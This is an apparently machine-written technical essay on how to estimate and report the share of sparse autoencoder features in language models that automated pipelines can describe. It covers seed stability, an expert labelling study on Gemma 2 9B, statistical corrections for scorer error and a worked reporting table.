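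The difference in scores is useful evidence, but the scores themselves are harder to interpret. According to the paper, 12 of the 14 test passages were chosen for their activation, so a scorer that always answered "yes" could get 86% right. Stable features also activated more than twice as often as unstable ones, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

Unstable features may still reflect a real part of the model's activity, because their directions lie mostly in a smaller space that reappears from seed to seed. Each SAE may divide that space into features differently, much as two people can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. In an artificial dataset with known features, those confined to such a shared plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the SAEs, while the others reappeared in almost all of them.

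An interpretable share therefore describes one trained dictionary. If 60% of its features pass, a second SAE trained from another seed might also reach 60%, but with many different features, so the passing features are not a complete list of what people can interpret in the model. Neither study reports how much the share varies between seeds. Selecting recurring features seems to raise it somewhat. When Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE from the features most likely to reappear and trained it briefly, its average detection score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for an ordinary SAE.

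Stability can also reveal problems that detection scores miss. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could still get high detection scores, but few of their features reappeared across seeds. Training dozens of SAEs to measure stability takes a lot of compute, but it may be possible to estimate it with less. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicted which features were stable from six statistics of a single SAE, with an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 from activation frequency alone. That test used SAEs with 64 active features per token, where about 64% of features were stable, whereas almost none were stable in SAEs with 256 active features.

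## Expert diagnosis of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B

Comparing automated scores can show that an interpretable share is unstable, but people have to read the features to find which figure is closest to human judgement. In a November 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, three interpretability researchers each judged about a hundred features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to all 16,384 features in a dictionary. By this count, roughly half of the features are well explained, and most of the others have no coherent pattern.

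The SAE takes its input from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the researchers collected 20 activating passages, ranging from weak to strong activations, and descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama also scored every description, including its own, by fuzzing and detection, so self-preference could have affected those scores. A third score compares numerical representations of the description and the passages, and needs no scorer.

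### Five categories

The experts began with pairs of features that might divide one concept arbitrarily. By default, the software proposed pairs whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. One expert found a feature that activates on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. Both features had accurate descriptions, so both would count towards an interpretable share, and the arbitrary split is visible only when someone compares them.

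The experts then asked whether each remaining feature's descriptions matched the pattern in its passages and were specific enough to exclude other text. They classed a feature as well explained if its descriptions met both conditions, and otherwise looked for the reason. The descriptions might have missed a surface pattern, such as a shared word fragment ("missed syntax"), or a shared topic or tone ("missed context"), or the passages might have had nothing in common ("noisy activation"). Kim and colleagues attribute missed patterns to the explainer, and noisy activation and arbitrary splits to the SAE.

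After the classifier had extended each expert's labels, the dictionary divided as follows:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy activation | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Missed context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Missed syntax | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Arbitrary split | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The experts' totals are close for the two large categories. Missed patterns in syntax and context together add up to between 5% and 9%, but the experts divided them very differently between the two types.

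### From a hundred labels to sixteen thousand

In about two hours each, the experts gave a final category to only 88, 85 and 106 of the features in these totals, or around 0.6% of the dictionary per expert. The classifier labelled nearly all the rest. For single features, it doesn't use the text of the passages or the descriptions, only eleven numbers that summarise the automated scores, the agreement among the three explainers and the feature's activations.

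One expert ignored the automated scores, another said they had hardly any influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement as a result. The classifier therefore reintroduces scores that had little effect on the hand labels, so the 45 to 51% figure is not an independent check on automated scoring.

The small categories depend on very few examples. One expert found three features with missed syntax, which the classifier extended to 70. Another found six, which the classifier extended to 1,187.

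Kim and colleagues measured agreement between experts with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the proportion of features on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.481 to 0.663, and the experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones. The study's figures imply that the three pairs of experts had only 16, 18 and 25 hand-labelled features in common. If kappa covers just these features, one changed label would move the raw agreement by 4 to 6 percentage points.

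Two researchers in *From Input to Output* (2026) agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.826 on 40 features. But this kappa measures agreement only on whether an interpretation was plausible, which is easier to judge than which of five categories a feature belongs to.

To check the labels, one of the study's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 separately relabelled the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. The author then chose the final label for each feature after reading Claude's reasons, without seeing the experts' labels. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reference labels reflect the author's interpretation and are not ground truth. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, the average of the five categories' F1 scores, which weights each category equally even though only 11 of the 233 features had missed context and 16 had missed syntax.

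| Source of labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, all labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, hand labels | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, extended labels | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The extended labels did badly, but the software was designed to steer the experts towards ambiguous features, so the 233 features include a higher share of difficult cases than a random sample would. These figures therefore don't show how accurate the classifier is on ordinary features.

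The 0.62 for three experts also needs careful interpretation. At least one expert hand-labeled each feature in the reference set, so combining the experts replaced all the extended labels with hand labels. The other 98.6% of the dictionary would not benefit in this way.

The experts' labels also recovered 23% to 44% of the arbitrary splits in the reference set, so the dictionary probably contains more of them than the first table shows. But even four times the highest expert's count would be only 1.4% of features.

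Kim and colleagues conclude that the labels are good enough to identify the main source of failure, noisy activation, but not to diagnose individual features. That seems fair, though all three classifiers worked from the same eleven numbers and could share the same mistakes.

### A screening threshold below chance

Kim and colleagues tried labelling the features without experts. Their score-only rule sets aside likely splits, then counts a feature as well explained if its average score reaches 0.35. On the reference set, the rule recovered 84% of the well-explained features, while individual experts recovered 55% to 75%. But it also counted 58% of the noisy features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% of them, while the experts identified 67% to 87%.

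A pass mark of 0.35 is very lenient. All three scores have a chance level of 0.5, so a description that gave the scorer no information should usually pass. In the software, however, the mark only filters out the weakest features before experts review the rest, so a low setting makes sense there.

Kim and colleagues' reason for choosing 0.35, that it roughly balances the two categories, is harder to follow. If this means that about half of the features average below 0.35, those features' descriptions do worse than guessing. That would be surprising, because Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 with a larger dictionary on the same model. It would also suggest that some of the scores are not on the scale described.

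The 58% figure applies to one lenient rule, not to automated scoring in general. A threshold of 0.7 would presumably pass fewer noisy features and fewer well-explained ones.

### Correcting a share for the scorer's mistakes

If a rule's error rates are known, one can work backwards from the share it reports. Let $\theta$ be the true share of well-explained features, $s$ the proportion of these that the rule passes (its sensitivity), and $f$ the proportion of all other features that it passes (its false-positive rate). The observed share is then

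$$p = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Suppose the true share is 48%, the middle of the experts' range. With the score-only rule's rates,

$$p = 0.84 \times 0.48 + 0.58 \times 0.52 \approx 0.70$$

so a paper would report 70%. Strictly speaking, the 58% applies only to noisy features. These make up 84% to 89% of the features that are not well explained, so the overall false-positive rate would be between about 0.48 and 0.65 whatever happened to the others.

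Solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for proportions estimated from language models' judgments. The paper also shows that the observed share is too high when the true share is below $f/(f + 1 - s)$, which is 78% with these rates, and too low when it is above.

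The correction is very sensitive to errors in the observed share because the denominator is only 0.26. As the true share goes from 0% to 100%, the observed share rises only from 58% to 84%, so estimating the true share from the observed share multiplies any error by almost four. An observed 70% corresponds to a true share of 46%, but an error of 3 points in either direction shifts that estimate by 11.5 points, to 35% or 58%.

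The correction amplifies errors much less when the judge is more accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its false-positive rate was 0.032. The denominator, sensitivity minus false-positive rate, is therefore 0.84, and a 3-point error grows to only 3.6 points.

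The error rates are estimates too. If people label $m_1$ well-explained features and $m_0$ others to measure the rates, and the rule then judges $n$ features, the approximate variance given by Lee and colleagues is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}{(s-f)^2}$$

Even with 100 hand-labelled features of each type and the rule judging the entire dictionary, the 95% margin is about 24 points either way, so a corrected estimate of 48% would have an interval of 24% to 72%. Almost all of this margin comes from uncertainty in the rule's error rates. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that judging more items cannot remove uncertainty about the judge. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 hand-labelled examples per condition were too few for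 a precise corrected figure.

With a rule this weak, it would be easier to leave the scores out. A margin of 5 points would take about 2,200 hand labels of each type if one used the correction, but only 384 labels in total if people simply judged a random sample of features. The experts took less than a minute per feature to decide whether it was well explained, so a sample of 384 would take one person five or six hours. (The margin would not cover that person's own mistakes.)

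One can also start from the hand-labelled sample and let the scores adjust it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes this method, called PPI++, as

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{rest}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of sampled features that people labelled interpretable. The bracket compares how often the rule passes features outside the sample with how often it passes those inside. If the rule is uninformative, the best $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the hand labels. A weak rule therefore does little harm, but it also reduces the labelling only slightly. With the rates above, scoring the whole dictionary would reduce the hand labels needed from 384 to about 353.

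Comparisons between SAEs need extra caution, because a scorer's error rates measured once may not hold for every SAE. In a similar case, Fiedler used one set of error rates for a judge scoring two language models' answers to biology questions. The judge's denominator was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. With shared error rates, the first model appeared to be 33 points more accurate than the second, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, but it was actually about 5 points less accurate.

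### Error rates from difficult features

The 84% and 58% rates come from 233 features chosen to be difficult, so the correction from 48% to 70% only illustrates the method. These rates are not suitable for correcting a share from another study or from the rest of this dictionary.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the hand-labelled set contains a different mix of good and bad items, provided that the judge's error rates within each group stay the same. Selecting ambiguous features probably breaks this condition, because a scorer is likely to make more mistakes on them. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting bias. If the rates on ordinary features are really $s^*$ and $f^*$, it is

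$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,(s^* - s) + (1-\theta)(f^* - f)}{s - f}$$

If the score-only rule passed 90% of well-explained features and 30% of the others in a random sample, a true share of 48% would give an observed share of 59%. Correcting this with the rates from the difficult features would give 3%, which is much further from the true share than the uncorrected 59%.

Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check items chosen at random with known probabilities. In their simulated comparison of four AI agents, correction with fixed error rates was off by as much as 24.5 points, while random checks kept the bias below 0.3 points. One of Kim and colleagues' experts similarly asked for a random sample of the automatically labelled features to verify.

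### Bad descriptions and bad features

If the experts' labels are right, an explainer that found every missed pattern would raise the well-explained share of this dictionary only from 45–51% to 53–56%. Most of the remainder would require a different SAE.

The noisy category may be too large, however, because experts may have missed some patterns. One expert rejected a description about missing things until noticing that the passages expressed the idea in phrases like "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that features with several meanings, or with a pattern only in the model's output, may need a category of their own.

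FADE, the method by Puri and colleagues, tries to distinguish bad descriptions from bad features automatically. It uses four measures:

- **Clarity:** whether text that a language model writes from the description activates the feature more than ordinary text does.
- **Responsiveness:** whether real passages that express the described concept activate the feature more than passages that don't.
- **Purity:** whether the feature's strong activations occur only on that concept.
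- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept.

The feature for "under someone's belt", described only as "belt", had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity, which suggests the description is close but too vague. Another feature had a good description of its main concept but low purity, because the feature itself has several meanings and also activated on other things. Low purity alone doesn't show that a feature has several meanings, because Puri and colleagues also found it in a feature whose description was too broad.

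In another study, an SAE on Gemma 2 2B had a cluster of features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. Imprecise descriptions may therefore account for more of the problem than the 5% to 9% in the expert study, although the two studies used different SAEs and explainers.

Better explainer models raised clarity, but with diminishing returns. Clarity is 0 when the two sets of text are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate perfectly. It averaged 0.39 with the very small Llama 3.2 1B as the explainer, 0.58 with GPT-4o mini and 0.61 with GPT-4o. Giving the explainer 50 passages instead of 5 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60. With the same description method, clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the SAE's dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 65,000 features. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely, which makes them harder to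 put into words.

An explainer can also run experiments. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 propose several explanations for a feature, write sentences to test them, observe the feature's actual activations and revise the explanations. Neuronpedia had described one feature as responding to negative contractions with "n't". In the tests, it did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and the revised description covered only "can't".

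The comparison of SAGE with Neuronpedia's approach covered three models, with ten features from each of four layers. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences, written by a language model from the feature's description, that activate the feature to at least half of its known maximum. Averaged over the twelve layers, it rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's approach to 0.59 with SAGE. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score on unseen text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain is on the task SAGE itself performs, writing sentences that activate the feature. An interpretable share based on simulation would probably rise much less than one based on generation. With 120 features in total, the size of either gain is uncertain.

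*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same feedback in training, rewarding an explainer according to how its descriptions activate the feature. It also reports more faithful descriptions than existing methods produce.

More precise descriptions do not always reveal a single concept. SAGE's description of one feature lists "amnesty" together with "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". A scorer could use this list to predict activations well enough for the feature to pass a threshold, but an expert could still reasonably call the feature noisy. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that repeated revision usually improved on the first description, but that for one feature it kept producing explanations with different meanings, one of them about code and equations.

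## Reporting the share and the remainder

Readers can allow for a lenient threshold or an unusual sample only if the paper states it. It isn't clear how often papers do. Van der Ben and colleagues' study has an appendix they call a survey of how researchers evaluate SAEs, but it summarises what earlier papers found and doesn't count how many state their corpus, sampling, explainer, scorer or threshold.

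Many of the studies described so far report an average or median score, so they have no threshold to state. Several count their dead or rare features in the text. Only Kim and colleagues divide a whole dictionary into categories that add up to 100%.

### Existing recommendations

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five fields:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
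| Corpus | Name, size and type of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how they were chosen |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | The ICC, the overlap between top-ranked features, or both |

The checklist's fields come from the settings that varied in the paper's experiments. Those experiments all used the same scorer, which probably explains why the checklist has no field for it, even though the paper's appendix lists the scorer's size as a known influence on scores. The checklist also has no field for the threshold, the non-activating test passages, the features that received no score, or a random baseline. A paper could therefore complete the checklist and report "60% interpretable" without stating the denominator.

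Their second proposal is a Stability Check, which researchers run before they attribute a difference in scores to the SAEs. They repeat the evaluation several times and change one setting, by default the draw of passages, because that is the cheapest to repeat. They then calculate the ICC and the "lift", which compares the $k$ highest-scoring features in two runs, $A$ and $B$. If $N$ is the number of features scored,

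$$J_k = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J_k}{k/(2N-k)}$$

The denominator of the lift approximates the overlap expected by chance. A metric passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and its lift is at least 2. Van der Ben and colleagues regard passing as a minimum condition for reliable comparison, not as proof that the scores measure interpretability.

None of their four metrics reaches the required ICC across draws on either model. The best result is 0.349, for fuzzing on Pythia. The lift criterion is much easier to meet. With 239 features, a lift of 2 means two runs have an average of only about 0.8 features in common among their ten best. Fuzzing on Pythia passes with a lift of 6.2, although the study calls fuzzing unreliable. Detection on Pythia passes for the ten best features (2.09) but fails for the twenty best (1.76). Researchers who use the check should therefore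 choose $k$ in advance and give more weight to the ICC.

The ICC is also more useful for an interpretable share because it shows how much noise there is. The share itself can be the same in every run and still be biased.

A protocol in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* covers the baseline that the checklist omits. It has four steps:

1. Train the three frozen versions alongside the new SAE, with the same data and hyperparameters.
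2. Evaluate all four on every metric used to argue that the new SAE has learned meaningful features.
3. Repeat with several seeds where feasible.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

For the first step, Korznikov and colleagues recommend drawing the frozen decoder's random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, and drawing those for the other two versions uniformly from all directions. The choice matters because a weak baseline makes the new SAE look better. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK frozen decoder explained 57% of the variance with covariance-matched directions and 43% with uniform ones.

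Matched directions, the recommended choice, can also fail badly. On Llama 3 8B, the JumpReLU frozen decoder with matched directions explained none of the variance and identified concepts no better than chance, while with uniform directions it explained 29% of the variance and identified concepts with 69% accuracy. Almost any SAE would beat the matched baseline in this case, so it would be safer to train both baselines and keep the stronger one.

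The protocol doesn't cover thresholds or denominators. Korznikov and colleagues state how many features in their own SAEs were dead, but the protocol's four steps don't include reporting this.

### A report that adds up to 100%

A full report puts every feature in the dictionary into exactly one category. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, and a researcher runs it on 10 million tokens of web text. 384 features never activate, and another 1,600 activate too rarely to provide enough test passages. The researcher draws 400 at random from the 14,400 scoreable features that remain, has a language model describe them, and counts a detection score of at least 0.8 as a pass. Of the 400, 240 pass, so an estimated 60% of scoreable features would pass, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 65%.

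Two people then read the activating passages of the 160 failures independently. Both see a pattern in 32 of them, neither sees one in 104, and they disagree about 24, which the researcher records as undetermined. If $n_j$ of the $n$ sampled features have outcome $j$, and $N_s$ of the dictionary's $N$ features are scoreable, then the outcome's share of the dictionary is

$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{N_s}{N} \times \frac{n_j}{n}$$

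Each sampled feature represents 14,400/400, or 36, features, which gives the following table:

| Outcome | Sampled | Features in dictionary | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 240 | 8,640 | 52.7% | 48.5% to 57.0% |
| Failed, pattern visible to a human | 32 | 1,152 | 7.0% | 4.7% to 9.4% |
| Failed, no pattern found | 104 | 3,744 | 22.9% | 19.1% to 26.6% |
| Undetermined | 24 | 864 | 5.3% | 3.2% to 7.3% |
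| Too rare to score | – | 1,600 | 9.8% | Counted |
| Dead | – | 384 | 2.3% | Counted |
| Total | 400 | 16,384 | 100% | |

The interpretable share is 60% of scoreable features or 52.7% of all features, and a paper can lead with either if it also prints the table. The remainder, 47.3% of the dictionary, consists of the 35.2% that failed (including the undetermined features), the 9.8% that were too rare and the 2.3% that were dead.

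The last two categories have no sampling error, because the researcher counts them over the whole dictionary. But the counts depend on the amount of text. If a feature activates on each token independently with probability $p$, the chance that it never activates in $T$ tokens is about $e^{-pT}$. Korznikov and colleagues call a feature dead if it activates on fewer than one token in a million. A feature exactly at that limit has a 73% chance of never activating in 320,000 tokens, the size of each corpus that van der Ben and colleagues used, but almost no chance of never activating in 10 million.

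The counts also depend on the minimum activation and the number of passages required. Van der Ben and colleagues ignored activations of 0.1 or less on Pythia and 100 or less on Apertus. Of the 300 Pythia features they sampled, 42 had no activating passage in the Pile, 115 had between one and nine, and 143 had at least ten. A rule that required ten passages would have left more than half of the sample unscored. A report should therefore state the number of tokens, the minimum activation and the minimum number of passages.

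The features that are too rare might pass if the researcher ran more text. In the example, the interpretable share of the dictionary would rise to 62.5% if all 1,600 passed and stay at 52.7% if none did. Bricken and colleagues' experience with very rare features suggests that the true share could be near the lower end. This range is most useful for comparing dictionaries with very different numbers of rare features.

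Human readers should also check some of the features that passed. If the same two people read 60 of them, chosen at random, and accept the descriptions of 51, the acceptance rate is 85%, plus or minus 9 points. The report should give this rate beside the table, whose first row should still show how many features passed the automated test. Together with the readings of the failures, the rate can help estimate the scorer's error rates and so correct the share, but the readers would also have to judge the failed descriptions, since a feature can have a visible pattern and a bad description.

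Reconstruction error needs a separate line because it is a proportion of the model's activity, while the table counts features. If the SAE in the example explains 80% of the variance, the report should list the other 20% as outside the SAE. Multiplying 52.7% by 80% would not give the proportion of the model's activity that people can describe, since some features contribute far more than others. Shares weighted by frequency or variance address these differences.

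The error is also hard to judge without the number of active features. The standard ReLU SAE that van der Ben and colleagues trained on Apertus scored 0.99999 out of 1 for preserving the model's predictions, and their BatchTopK SAE scored 0.998. But roughly 4,080 of the ReLU SAE's 65,536 features (about 6%) were active on an average token, and the original activation has 4,096 entries. Near-perfect reconstruction is unremarkable for an SAE that uses about as many numbers as the activation it reconstructs.

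### The share at every threshold

The researcher in the example chose a threshold of 0.8, but the same 400 scores give a share at every other threshold too. A report can plot all of these shares as a curve and add a second curve for a baseline tested in the same way. If the baseline is a frozen-encoder SAE, a few points on the two curves might be:

| Threshold | Trained SAE | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
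| 0.6 | 92% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 2% |

These are shares of scoreable features. Readers who consider 0.8 too strict can look up the share at 0.7, where they will also see that the baseline rises from 12% to 30%. The same graph could include the curve for a rule that ignores the description, if it uses the same test items.

The margin of 4.8 points on the 60% applies to one threshold chosen in advance. If readers can pick a threshold after seeing the curve, they need a margin that holds at all thresholds at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a 95% margin of

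$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

which is 6.8 points for 400 features. The margin is only 2 points wider, and researchers no longer gain anything by searching for a favourable threshold. They should still fix the threshold for the headline figure in advance.

Neither margin accounts for the noise in each feature's score. This noise makes the curve flatter than it should be unless the researcher first averages several draws.

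### Wording the claim

A feature that fails is accurately described as "not interpreted by this pipeline." Calling it "uninterpretable" is a much stronger claim, because it implies that no explainer or person could find a pattern in it. That claim would be wrong for the 32 features in the example where both readers saw a pattern.

Calling the 104 features in which neither reader saw a pattern "uninterpretable" would also go too far. The readers may have missed a pattern, or it may be in the feature's effect on the model's output. "No pattern found" is accurate if the report says who looked and what they looked at. But the report should not imply that a better explainer would find the missing patterns, because many of these features may have none.

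Claims about passes need similar care. The researcher has 240 descriptions that passed, not 8,640, which is an estimate of how many would pass if the pipeline ran on the whole dictionary. An abstract could put it like this:

> We estimate that this pipeline would produce a description with a detection score of at least 0.8 for 52.7% of the SAE's 16,384 features (95% interval 48.5% to 57.0%). It would fail for 35.2%. Another 9.8% activated too rarely to score, and 2.3% never activated on 10 million tokens of web text. In a frozen-encoder baseline, 12% of scoreable features reached 0.8.

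### What full reporting costs

Some of the most useful additions take almost no extra work. The researcher already has to record activations to find test passages, so counting the dead and rare features takes no extra computation. The researcher can also calculate the threshold curve and its margin from existing scores.

Repeated scoring is also fairly quick. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiment on draws, writing one description and calculating four scores took about five calls to a language model, and they made about 1,000 calls an hour. At that rate, describing 400 features and scoring them by detection would take 800 calls and less than an hour. Five draws would take about four hours. Their tests had only 20 passages per feature, so a longer test would take longer to run.

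Training baselines takes extra compute. Each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so one frozen encoder would add about 12 hours, and all three frozen versions with three seeds each would add about 108. A group already training dozens of SAEs probably has enough compute for this. Someone evaluating a published SAE may not have its training data or code, and could use shuffled descriptions as a control that takes less compute, although this control tests something different.

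Human reading is the most laborious part, but a sample is manageable. At five minutes per feature, two people would need a combined 27 hours or so to each read the 160 failures, plus about two hours for the 60 passes at a minute each. If they read only 50 randomly chosen failures, the failures would take about eight hours, and the margin of error on the 7.0% with a visible pattern would grow from 2.3 points to about 4. A project that doesn't have time for even this can report the 35.2% as "failed, not examined by a human".

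### When an average is enough

There is a good case for using only an average score if the goal is to rank SAEs. An average uses each feature's exact score, while a share uses only which side of the threshold the score is on. If scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is near the middle, detecting the same small difference between two SAEs takes about 57% more features with shares than with averages. Using an average also avoids disputes over where to set the threshold, and flaws in the test that affect both SAEs equally cancel out in the comparison.

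However, an average discards the shape of the threshold curve. For scores between 0 and 1, it is the area under that curve:

$$\bar{s} = \int_0^1 \hat{p}(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Suppose every feature in one SAE scores 0.75, while in another, half the features score 0.95 and half score 0.55. Both average 0.75. At a threshold of 0.8, the interpretable share is 0% for the first and 50% for the second. At 0.7, the shares are 100% and 50%. Which SAE is better depends on whether someone needs a few very reliable descriptions or many adequate ones.

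The average can also hide how many features received a score. An SAE with 8,000 scoreable features that average 0.78 would rank above one with 14,400 that average 0.75, even if the second has many more features with good descriptions. *Beyond Token Scale* partly avoids this problem because its average includes features whose descriptions match no activating passage.

Some averages are also unstable, such as the average simulation scores, which swung between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues' comparison of designs depended on the metric too. On Pythia, the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.44 standard deviations below the standard SAE on simulation but practically the same on fuzzing.

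Differences between training seeds are another source of error. If $s$ is the standard deviation of an SAE's score across seeds, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives the smallest significant gap between two SAEs with $S$ seeds each as

$$|\Delta|^* = t\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

where $t$ is the critical value for a 95% test. With one seed per SAE and $s$ estimated from five, the gap has to be about 3.9 times $s$. That comes to 0.008 on a benchmark that trains simple classifiers on SAE features. On a test of how well an SAE can separate a spurious cue from the property of interest, it is 0.09. With five seeds per SAE, the formula requires only about 1.5 times $s$. These figures are for other benchmarks, so anyone who ranks SAEs by average detection score would have to estimate $s$ for that score first.
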